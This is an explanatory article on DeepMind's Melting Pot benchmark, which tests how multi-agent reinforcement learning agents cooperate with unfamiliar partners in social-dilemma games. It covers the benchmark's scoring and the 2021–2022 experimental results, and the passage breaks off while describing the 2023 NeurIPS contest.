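# Melting Pot: DeepMind's test of how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners

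## Social dilemmas in simulated worlds, 2017–2020

Melting Pot is an open-source set of simulated multi-player games for testing artificial agents. The AI company DeepMind released it in 2021 and expanded it in 2022. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explained in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that it measures how well a group of agents that trained together copes with players it has never met.

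The agents are trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent is a program that observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over millions of steps it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward in the long run. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one world, and each one's behaviour affects what the others experience. This makes learning harder, because the world each agent faces keeps changing as the others learn. The worlds are two-dimensional grids seen from above, as in a simple video game. They are partially observable, so each agent sees only the part of the map around itself.

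When players' interests coincide fully, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive games, players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, argue that pure conflict is rare outside board games, since adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate.

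### From one choice to a thousand steps

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates, but individuals have a reason not to. For decades researchers studied such dilemmas with matrix games, where two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting, and a small table gives the four possible payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T.

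The usual definition requires that mutual cooperation beat mutual defection (R > P), beat being the only cooperator (R > S), and beat an even chance of exploiting and being exploited (2R > T + S). There must also be a reason to defect. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating with one (T > R). Fear means that defecting against a defector pays better than being exploited by one (P > S). Both words are just names for inequalities, and nothing hangs on what a player feels. The three classic games differ in which of the two they contain:

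| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Only the other player cooperates (T) | Only this player cooperates (S) | Both defect (P) | Reason to defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Both |

Joel Leibo and others at DeepMind thought this left out too much. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out that real dilemmas stretch over time, that cooperation comes in degrees, and that each party can partly see what the other is starting to do. They treated cooperation as a property of a whole policy rather than a single move. An agent must therefore learn both what to choose and how to do it, and one choice may be much harder to carry out than the other.

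They tested the idea on two grid games, with two agents, each training its own small neural network. In Gathering, the players collect apples worth one point each. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The team varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired while both were in play. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

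In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, each wolf within a set radius receives a reward, and the reward per wolf is higher if both are there. Raising this bonus or widening the radius led to more captures with both wolves present. Some pairs of agents met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

To see which matrix games these worlds contained, the team took policies from settings that had produced cooperation and settings that had produced defection, matched them against each other, and averaged the rewards into a payoff matrix. Gathering mostly came out as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Wolfpack yielded all three classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two worlds can therefore have the same kind of matrix, yet larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues'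 explanation is that the extra capacity went into the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering that was defection, because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack it was cooperation, because hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone.

This is good evidence that the steps between choice and outcome matter. It is weaker evidence about how cooperative the agents are, because "cooperating" in Gathering only means leaving the other player alone, and an agent has no reason to do otherwise when apples are plentiful enough.

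### The definition for many players, and how to draw it

With more than two players a four-cell matrix no longer suffices, because a player's payoff depends on how many of the others cooperate. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, restated the definition for $N$ players. A sequential social dilemma, on their version, is a game together with two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperation and the other defection. Let $R_c(\ell)$ be the average return of the cooperators, and $R_d(\ell)$ that of the defectors, when $\ell$ players cooperate and the rest defect. The conditions are:

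1. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
2. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited by defectors: $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$.
3. At least one of two properties holds. Fear: $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ when $i$ is small enough. Greed: $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ when $i$ is large enough.

Read literally, $R_c(0)$ is an average over no players. The paper's two-player examples show that it refers to a single cooperator among defectors, and that $i$ in the third condition counts the *other* players who cooperate. The conditions no longer require 2R to exceed T + S.

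A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows these conditions in one picture. The horizontal axis gives the number $\ell$ of other players who cooperate, from 0 to $N-1$. One curve shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and the other shows what that player earns by defecting, $R_d(\ell)$. The game contains fear if the defection curve is higher at the left, where few others cooperate, and greed if it is higher at the right. The first two conditions hold when the right end of the cooperation curve is higher than the left end of both curves.

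The classic games are the smallest cases, with $\ell$ equal to 0 or 1. With the payoffs in the table, the Prisoner's Dilemma has a cooperation line from 0 to 3 and a defection line from 1 to 4, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. In Stag Hunt, the cooperation line runs from 0 to 4 and crosses the defection line, which runs from 1 to 3, so cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates. The lines also cross in Chicken, where cooperation runs from 1 to 3 and defection from 0 to 4, but there cooperating is better only if the other player defects.

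*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still use the same three conditions to define a social dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* tests language models on descendants of the two games described next. Under this definition, whether a game counts as a dilemma depends on which policies the researcher has labelled as cooperation and defection, and in a complex world that labelling is a matter of judgement.

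### Commons Harvest

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues introduced the first of the two games, which they called the commons game, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Players collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. At each step, the probability that an apple regrows in an empty spot is 0.1 if there are more than four apples within a radius of two squares, 0.05 if there are three or four, 0.01 if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. A patch that players strip bare therefore stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends. Each player gains by picking quickly, even though the group benefits when players hold back. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either player.

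An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked what they came across, and left the apple stock healthy. Then they became good at picking, and the apples ran out halfway through the episode. At the low point, the agents collected less than half what they had gathered at the start of training, when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, ending slightly above its original level.

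By the third phase, the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam that took players out of the game. With several players out at any moment, fewer were picking apples, and the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the harvest was much less sustainable. Judged only by the total number of apples, the third phase could have been mistaken for restraint. The team could tell the difference because it also measured how equal the rewards were, how late in the episode they came, and how much time players spent untagged.

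The beam also allowed a kind of ownership. When only one agent in twelve had it, that agent kept the others out of a territory, harvested there sustainably and got more reward than they did. When all twelve had it, maps with walled regions and single entrances produced more inequality than open ones. A Schelling diagram from late in training compared using the beam with not using it. An agent always got more reward by using it, but the group's total reward was highest when seven players refrained.

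### Clean Up and inequity aversion

Commons Harvest requires restraint from players, while Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, requires work. Apples worth one point each grow in a field watered by a separate river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples in proportion. Above a certain level of waste no apples grow, and each episode starts just past that level, so somebody has to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward and takes time away from collecting apples, but everyone in the field benefits.

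The paper used five players in both Clean Up and its own version of the harvest game, which had somewhat different regrowth rates. Instead of the time-out beam, players had a fine that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. To check that the games were dilemmas, the team made some agents cooperate and others defect. In the harvest game, it stopped the cooperators from picking where apples were sparse, and in Clean Up, it removed the defectors' ability to clean. Schelling diagrams of the resulting returns met the conditions for a social dilemma.

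Ordinary self-interested agents failed in both games. The remedy that the paper tried comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, whichever side of the inequality they are on. In their formula the utility of player $i$, with payoff $r_i$, is

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i D_i - \beta_i A_i.$$

Here $D_i$ adds up how far each better-off player is ahead of player $i$, $A_i$ adds up how far each worse-off player is behind, and both totals are divided by the number of other players:

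$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\frac{\max(0,\,r_j - r_i)}{N-1}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\frac{\max(0,\,r_i - r_j)}{N-1}.$$

The term with $\alpha_i$ penalizes an agent for having less than others and the term with $\beta_i$ for having more, which the paper likens to envy and guilt. Players in a game of many steps receive rewards at different times, so both terms compare running tallies, $e_j^t = \gamma\lambda e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$, in which older rewards fade. Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future, and $\lambda$ is a setting for how fast the tally fades. Every agent can see every tally. The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose one of five players has a tally of 10 and the other four have 6. The guilt penalty then lowers the leader's reward by 0.2 points at that step, and the envy penalty lowers each of the others' rewards by 5.

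The two penalties worked in different games. In Clean Up, guilt solved the problem. In groups of five guilty agents, two did the cleaning and the total harvest was large. Envy did not help there, because fining an idler does not clean the river. In the harvest game, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could keep the group from stripping the orchard by fining those who overpicked. Timing seems to explain much of this. Both penalties apply as soon as an agent overpicks or idles, long before the shared loss arrives, and the benefit disappeared when the team delayed them.

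Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that fines consumed a huge share of what the envious groups produced. They also acknowledged that the guilty agents were "quite exploitable" and succeeded only when nearly everyone in the group was guilty as well.

### Good behaviour among familiar partners

That last admission points to a wider gap in this research, which did not test whether agents could handle unfamiliar partners. Each study's main results describe agents playing with the partners they had trained with. The 2017 payoff matrices did mix policies from separate runs, but only to classify the games. A group might share its apples because its members had learned something general about sharing, or because each had adapted to four particular neighbours, and the reported returns were consistent with either explanation.

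Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that agents can score much worse with unfamiliar partners, even partners trained with the same algorithm in the same game. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. In Laser Tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, pairs that had trained together on the smallest map earned a combined 30.44 points, while swapped pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, where players saw less of the world, the losses were 62% and 72%. In a version of Gathering without tagging, the loss was only 0.3%, presumably because an agent there can ignore its partner. The loss therefore depends on how much the game requires players to respond to each other. Training each agent against a mixture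 of policies cut the Laser Tag losses to between 5% and 15%.

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) also reports that agents which always trained with the same partners could not cooperate with a new one. Performance measured during training can hide this problem entirely. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a competitive two-player game, an agent's win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% while its win rate against an outside opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%.

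By 2020 several of the same researchers were arguing that cooperation deserved a field of its own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Leibo wrote with Dafoe and others, divides the abilities involved into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms. They argued that machine learning had focused too much on games of pure conflict. Studies of such games received some 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers gave to multi-agent work, against 2% in economics. They called for training environments in which cooperative skill is necessary, learnable and measurable, and for algorithms that carry social norms over to new co-players. Otherwise, for example, a self-driving car might do well among other automated cars but struggle with human drivers who inch forward at a junction. They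 also warned that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude others, and is hard to separate from skill at coercion.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), published a year before the agenda, had suggested a possible source for the test that the agenda lacked. The paper was about training. When one agent solves a social problem, its new behaviour creates a new problem for the others, so a group can generate its own challenges. For the same reason, it takes little work to create a new test, because putting unfamiliar players into a familiar game makes it a new task.

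## The first Melting Pot and its test with strangers, 2021

Melting Pot applied this idea. Researchers normally judge a machine-learning system on examples it did not see in training. For an image classifier, such examples are easy to get, because people can always label more pictures. An agent that learns by acting needs a whole new environment, and Leibo and colleagues compare building one to designing a new computer game. In a game with several players, replacing some of them is enough, because each player is part of the others' environment. Reinforcement learning can produce the replacements, which saves much of the human labour.

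The paper defines a scenario as a substrate combined with a background population. The substrate is the game world without its players, including the map, objects, rules and rewards. The agents under test, which trained together in that substrate, are the focal population. The background population consists of other trained players, called bots, that the focal population meets only at test time. Each scenario places a fixed number of players from each population in the substrate.

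### A fleet of cars and three requirements

The design is based on the example of a self-driving car manufacturer, which has to build a whole fleet without knowing what other cars will be on the road. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or they may sell well enough to become the majority. Their share can also change overnight, for instance if a competitor recalls its cars. In announcing the release of *Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) added that traffic is itself a social dilemma. Each car has an incentive to get its own passenger there as fast as possible, but when they all try to do so, congestion slows everyone down.

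Leibo and colleagues drew three requirements from the example. Agents from the population, singly or in groups, must:

1. do well across a range of situations in which individuals depend on one another;
2. deal effectively with unfamiliar individuals, who may be human;
3. give a good answer to the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

No humans take part in the tests, so the bots have to stand in for every kind of stranger.

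### The protocol

Developers may train their agents on the substrate for any length of time and by any method, except that they may not train against the bots. During training they may, for example, show each agent the others' observations and rewards, as long as the finished agent can act without this information. The result is a population of policies, each with a probability of being drawn.

At test time, the evaluators fill each focal place with a policy drawn independently from that population, and fill the remaining places with bots. The test is zero-shot, so the agents don't learn any further. They can still respond to earlier events in the episode because their networks have a memory.

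The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal players. For a game with $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal, it is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of player $i$ over an episode, and $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, so the bots' rewards are not counted. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random draw of players and chance events in the game.

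Drawing players independently penalizes a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents trained together in Clean Up, a game in which somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow, and two of them learned to do all the cleaning. If a scenario needs four focal players, the chance of drawing no cleaner is $(5/7)^4$, or about 26%. The developer cannot prevent this by asking for one cleaner per group. Agents do best if they divide the work during the episode, each watching what the others do and taking on whatever is missing.

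Scenarios differ in who is in the majority. In resident mode, most players are focal, and the scenario usually tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few strangers present. In visitor mode, most players are bots, and the focal players often have to recognize and follow the bots' conventions. Some scenarios have equal numbers of focal players and bots.

In the universalization test, the evaluators draw one focal policy and put a copy of it in every place, with no bots. Seven copies of an agent that only harvests or only cleans the river will do badly, because the group needs both. Since this test involves no strangers, a developer could build it into training, and it would then no longer measure generalization. Leibo and colleagues kept it because it helps diagnose failures.

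### Making the bots

A designer first chooses the behaviour for a scenario, then looks for a reward that will produce it. The designer can attach a reward to any event the game software reports, such as one player eating an apple or hitting another with a beam. This makes the bot's problem easier than that of the focal agents, which must learn from the pixels on their screen and the game's own rewards.

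Some behaviours were too complicated to train with a single reward. For these, the team trained one network to carry out several simple behaviours on command and wrote a short script to switch between them. One Clean Up bot cleans as long as at least one other player is cleaning, and otherwise tries to eat. A stricter version cleans only if at least two others are cleaning. When five focal players meet two of these stricter bots, two of the five must start cleaning before the bots join in. After that, one of the two can go back to eating apples, because each bot still sees two other players cleaning.

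The team then trained the bots alongside agents likely to behave like the focal population, because the bots, too, would meet players they had never seen. In a rock-paper-scissors game, for instance, bots that specialized in one of the three moves trained with others that pursued the normal reward. Finally, the team ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other bots and rejected those that did not do what they had been trained to do.

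This method can produce a partner with an ability that existing agents lack. In one version of Commons Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only if players leave some unpicked, the apples are in rooms with two entrances. A pair can hold a room only if each guards one entrance and neither overpicks. The team knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn this kind of trust, so it penalized bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to guard its own entrance and pick only from its own half, which makes it a dependable partner. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that such a bot has no general grasp of trust, but a scenario tests how agents respond to a behaviour, regardless of how it was produced.

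### What the score counts

One of the Clean Up scenarios puts four focal players together with three bots that eat apples and never clean. The following figures are invented. Suppose that two focal players do most of the cleaning and earn 20 each, the other two earn 30 each, and the bots earn 60 each. The focal per-capita return is

$$\frac{20+20+30+30}{4} = 25,$$

and all seven players together earn $100 + 180 = 280$.

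Now suppose that the focal players use the game's beam, which removes whoever it hits for 50 steps, to keep the bots away from the orchard. They earn 40 each and the bots earn 5 each. The score rises from 25 to 40, while the total falls from 280 to $160 + 15 = 175$. By Melting Pot's main measure the second group is clearly better, though the seven players together earn over a third less. Some people would call this fair treatment of free riders and others a takeover, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

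In some scenarios, an agent scores highest by exploiting the other players. One scenario in the suite's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma places a single focal player among seven bots that nearly always cooperate, and its description states that the rational objective is to exploit them. In the 2021 experiment, ordinary agents trained with an algorithm called A3C averaged 30.9 in this scenario, while A3C agents trained to increase the group's reward averaged 5.7.

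Leibo and colleagues proposed secondary measures for effects like these. The background per-capita return is the average total reward of the bots, which falls from 60 to 5 in the invented example. They suggest it as a hint of how trained agents might affect people. A further measure shows how evenly the bots' rewards are spread. For $b$ bots with returns $r_i$, counting any negative return as zero, it is

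$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|r_i - r_j|}{2b\sum_i r_i}.$$

$Q$ equals 1 when all bots earn the same and $1/b$ when one of them earns everything. In the example, the bots lose their apples equally, so $Q$ is 1 both before and after the loss and needs to be read alongside the average.

Leibo and colleagues did not score the players' total reward because they wanted one clear measure for comparing algorithms and exposing unsolved problems. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gave a more specific reason: in zero-sum games, the games of pure conflict, the total is always zero. The total therefore can't be the single measure for the whole suite. But only four of the 21 substrates in the first release were zero-sum, so this reason doesn't rule out reporting the total for the other 17.

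### The 2021 experiment

The first release had 21 substrates, for two to sixteen players, and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on it. A3C was a well-established method, V-MPO was newer and among the best on many single-agent tests, and OPRE had been designed for games with several agents. The team also trained a prosocial variant of each, in which agents learn from the group's average reward instead of their own. It left the prosocial variants out of the comparison on zero-sum games, where that average is always zero. The team ran each algorithm once on each substrate, training one agent per player for a billion steps each. It used the settings from the algorithms' original publications without tuning them.

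Raw returns are hard to compare, because a good result is 4 points in one game and several hundred in another. The team therefore put them on a common scale with the help of two further agents. One picks its actions at random. The other, called an exploiter, is a self-interested A3C agent that trains directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps, which the tested agents may not do. For each scenario,

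$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the returns of the worst and best agents. These are often the random agent and the exploiter, but not always. In King of the Hill, a team game about holding the centre of the map, the bots were too strong for an exploiter to learn much against them. In Clean Up and the open version of Commons Harvest, exploiters failed because they were selfish in games that require cooperation.

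V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, and V-MPO's lead came from the competitive ones. Against one team of bots in King of the Hill, V-MPO agents averaged a return of 628, while A3C and OPRE agents averaged −895 and −942. Leibo and colleagues warned that any such ranking depends on how much weight each scenario is given.

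Comparing how agents score with their training partners and with strangers is more informative. The table gives some of the raw returns Leibo and colleagues published for two of the algorithms. Rows marked "training partners" show the self-play score, which is the reward agents earn with the partners they trained with.

| Game and company | OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Random | Exploiter |
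| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag Hunt, training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 | 26.8 | 25.4 | 1.2 | – |
| Stag Hunt, visiting hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 | 20.8 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| Commons Harvest (open), training partners | 16.2 | 64.0 | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 | – |
| Commons Harvest (open), with six hostile bots | 16.7 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 | 16.5 |
| Clean Up, training partners | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 188.6 | 0.1 | – |
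| Clean Up, with three free riders | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Metabolic Cycles, training partners | 237.9 | 5.1 | 185.6 | 73.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Metabolic Cycles, universalization | 1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | – |

### Prosocial agents among strangers

Stag Hunt has the sharpest reversal. Eight players walk around collecting tokens for "stag" or "hare". When one hits another with a beam, the two play a matrix game in which each player's move mixes stag and hare in proportion to the tokens it holds. Two stag players get 4 each, a hare player gets 2 whatever the other does, and a stag player who meets a hare player gets nothing. A player with three stag tokens and one hare token therefore gets $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 2 = 3.5$ against a pure stag player but only 0.5 against a pure hare player. Whoever earns less in the encounter leaves the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps.

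Prosocial OPRE agents earned higher returns than any others with their training partners. When one of them visited seven bots that mostly played hare, its return dropped to 2.4, a score of 0.02 on the common scale. Selfish OPRE scored 0.47. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because prosocial agents also did worse when they visited bots that played *stag*, where nobody was defecting on them. Prosocial OPRE scored 16.4 there, against 34.1 for the selfish version, and the gaps for the other two algorithms were similar. Another likely reason is that an agent trained on the group's average reward has no incentive to collect rewards itself rather than let others collect them, while the focal per-capita return counts only what the focal players collect.

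The bots' returns fit this reading. On average, bots got higher returns with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, usually without their returns becoming less equal. In Chicken, the bots' returns rose a great deal but became slightly less equal, probably because not every bot could find a prosocial partner to exploit. These results exclude zero-sum games and all resident-mode scenarios, which have too few bots for a good sample, so they do not cover cases like the invented one above, where a focal majority drives out a minority.

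Overall, the prosocial variants scored below their selfish counterparts, partly because of how they were trained. When every agent receives the group's average reward, an idle agent gets as much as a busy one, and it is hard to tell whose actions earned the reward. The team suspected this "lazy agent" problem in the two chemistry games and in Collaborative Cooking, where prosocial agents did not benefit the bots either.

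Clean Up was the exception. Groups of selfish agents harvested nothing, whichever algorithm trained them, and only prosocial groups kept the river clean enough for apples to grow. Prosocial groups managed this even with three free riders, though their returns fell by more than 70%. The paper states that only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random in this game, but the raw returns suggest a narrower claim, since selfish agents did well when others cleaned. Selfish OPRE agents averaged 330.6 when visiting four bots that rarely did anything but clean, compared with 69.1 for the random agent. Leibo and colleagues concluded from the mixed results that doing well across the suite will take agents that can be selfish or prosocial as the situation requires.

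### Cooking and chemistry

In Collaborative Cooking, where players have to work through recipes together, every algorithm earned zero with its training partners, the same as the random agent. In one test, set in the kitchen with a counter that nobody can cross, a single A3C agent that joined three bots averaged 211.7. The random agent averaged 198.6 in the same place, evidently because the bots did the cooking, so the A3C agent's high return is weak evidence of teamwork.

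The chemistry game Metabolic Cycles shows why the universalization test is useful. Players carry molecules to keep two food-producing cycles of reactions going, and both cycles need energy that constantly drains away. OPRE agents averaged 237.9 in training and between 138 and 178 in the four scenarios with bots, among the best results in those scenarios. When one agent was copied into every place, the average was 1.5. The agents had evidently specialized, and each relied on others to do the rest. Independent sampling alone did little to expose this, presumably because a few random draws usually include both kinds of specialist and some of the bots were specialists too.

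### What one run can support

Training starts from random settings and involves chance throughout, so running the same algorithm twice can produce quite different agents. The agents within one group do not count as repeated trials, because they learned from one another. Playing more test episodes only measures the same group more precisely.

Later work on single agents suggests how large the problem is. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods 20 times each on eight simulated control tasks. With three runs per method, they could not tell which methods were better. The margin of error, which cannot be computed from a single run, averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree so closely that their margin was narrower than the margin from all 20. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement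 Learning* (2023) advises that even five runs are almost always too few for strong claims.

Melting Pot used few training runs, even for a field where small numbers were common. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that most used few training runs, which they attributed to the cost of computing. A third of the papers gave no proper estimate of uncertainty.

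In one run, a group of agents scored highest with its own partners and then earned almost nothing among strangers. That shows this can happen, but not how often. The best evidence on frequency comes from patterns that recur across algorithms, since each algorithm had its own run. All three selfish algorithms harvested nothing in Clean Up, and all three prosocial variants collapsed among the hare players.

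The ranking of the algorithms has much weaker support. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that using more environments reduces the uncertainty in overall scores, so an average over 21 substrates is less uncertain than any single score. But V-MPO's lead came from a few competitive games with one run each, and A3C came first when Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in revised form with three runs per substrate.

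## The larger suite and the public contest, 2022–2023

Agapiou and colleagues ran that second comparison on Melting Pot 2.0, which DeepMind released in 2022. It has over 50 substrates, more than twice as many as the first release, and over 250 scenarios, more than three times as many. It also adds roles, which can give players in the same game different jobs, with different kinds of observations and different actions. In the first release, these were the same for all players in a game. Developers know which roles a game allows and train agents for each, but they don't know which mix of roles a scenario will use.

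Agapiou and colleagues gave the suite two aims, human-like AI and human-compatible AI. For the first, they want to reverse-engineer human social abilities such as persuasion, reciprocity and building institutions, and build them into AI. They argue that people stand out for these abilities, and that human memory, attention and planning are ordinary for a mammal of that size. The second aim is to study the social effects of AI sooner. Researchers who build new capabilities usually test a system on its own and leave these effects for others to study afterwards. A simulated society could reveal some of them earlier, though how many depends on how closely the bots resemble people.

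### Finding the one partner who rows

Boat Race, one of the new games, builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Hume about rowing a boat together. Six players cross a river eight times, two to a boat, to reach apples on the far bank. They have 75 steps to pair up before each race and then 225 steps to cross. Anyone who fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode. Each rower can paddle or flail. If they paddle together, the boat moves one place every three steps. If one flails, the boat has a 10% chance of moving at that step, whatever the other does, and a partner who is paddling loses half a point.

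In one scenario, a single focal player joins five bots, four of which only flail while the fifth only paddles. The focal player does best if it finds the paddler and keeps choosing it. Agapiou and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The player can try one partner after another until it finds the right one, which wastes two of the eight races on average and four at worst if it always gets the partner it wants. Or it can take anyone for the first race and turn to watch the other boats, because paddling looks steady and flailing does not. This wastes one race at most. Both methods depend on remembering what particular players did earlier in the episode, so an agent that has only learned to paddle, or only learned to flail, can use neither.

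### New baselines and a reversed ranking

The team tested the same three algorithms as in 2021, again with prosocial variants. It renamed A3C to ACB, for "actor-critic baseline", because the agent had come to differ greatly from the published A3C algorithm. ACB rose from last place to first, with V-MPO second and OPRE third.

Agapiou and colleagues mainly attribute the change to PopArt, a part of the network that adjusts the learning signal to the size of the rewards. Rewards can differ by orders of magnitude between games, and within a game as agents improve, so a setting that works at one scale can fail at another. In 2021 V-MPO already had PopArt and the other two did not. Once ACB had it too, it overtook V-MPO, the more sophisticated algorithm. The explanation is only a hypothesis, since the team had also changed its hardware, readjusted the agents' settings and added many scenarios.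 OPRE also gained PopArt but still fell to last place, perhaps because it averaged its information about all the other players, which is a crude way to handle large groups. If the hypothesis is right, much of V-MPO's lead in 2021 came from its ability to handle large rewards, which has little to do with how well it handled unfamiliar partners.

Self-interested agents again did better on average than prosocial ones. Clean Up was again an exception, and so were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. The Stag Hunt result is surprising because prosocial agents' scores had collapsed there in 2021 when they visited players who hunted hare. But the new result averages all of the game's scenarios, so their scores may still have collapsed in one of them. No algorithm scored much above random play in Collaborative Cooking, the rock-paper-scissors games or a capture-the-flag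 game.

### Faults in the scaled scores

The team put returns on the same 0-to-1 scale as in 2021. The scale works as intended if the random agent is at the bottom and the exploiter is at the top, but in 16 scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent. These scenarios include Clean Up with free-riding visitors and four kitchens in which one cook never moves. A different exploiter solved the problem in five of the 16, all in a rock-paper-scissors game. In the other 11, the top of the scale may be very low. For example, if the best agent earned 2 points where a good player could earn 100, it would still get a perfect score.

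In one type of cooking scenario, the random agent did better than all the others and so set the standard for success. The bots there were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents obstructed them.

The scores in Coins are misleading for another reason, which is that the random agent's return was far below zero, so agents that play badly still appear to score well. Two players collect coins, each coin matching the colour of one of them. Any coin gives its collector 1 point, but a coin of the other player's colour also costs that player 2. If both players take every coin they can reach, each ends up near zero, because on average a player gains 2 points from every two coins it collects and loses 2 for every two the other player collects. If both take only their own colour, both finish with positive scores, but none of the tested agents learned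 to do this. With invented returns of −100 for the random agent and 5 for the best agent, an agent that gets 0 has a scaled score of 100/105, or 0.95.

### The 2023 contest and its definition of cooperation

These baselines became the standard of comparison for a public contest at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind organised it, with $10,000 in prizes. Over 600 people in more than 100 teams took part, according to the organisers' report, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024).

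The contest's organizers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", in many environments and with many kinds of partner. They used "social welfare" to mean the total reward of all players, including bots. The definition mentions welfare because skills that help agents cooperate can also be used to coerce. For example, an agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats.

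To measure this ability, the organisers used the average focal per-capita return over a range of scenarios:

$$CI(F) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim P}\big[\bar{R}(F \mid S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the method that produced the focal population, $S$ is a scenario drawn from the chosen range $P$, and $\bar{R}$ is the focal per-capita return. Social welfare enters the score only through the choice of scenarios, which the organisers limited to those where an agent *can* reach its goals while promoting welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2023) made a stronger claim in its announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, which stated that agents *must* cooperate to get a high return. If that is true, the focal return is a fair measure of cooperation. Otherwise, teams could get a high return without cooperation.

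### Games, phases and scoring

The contest used four games. Two were Clean Up, with seven players, and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, played with tokens like Stag Hunt.

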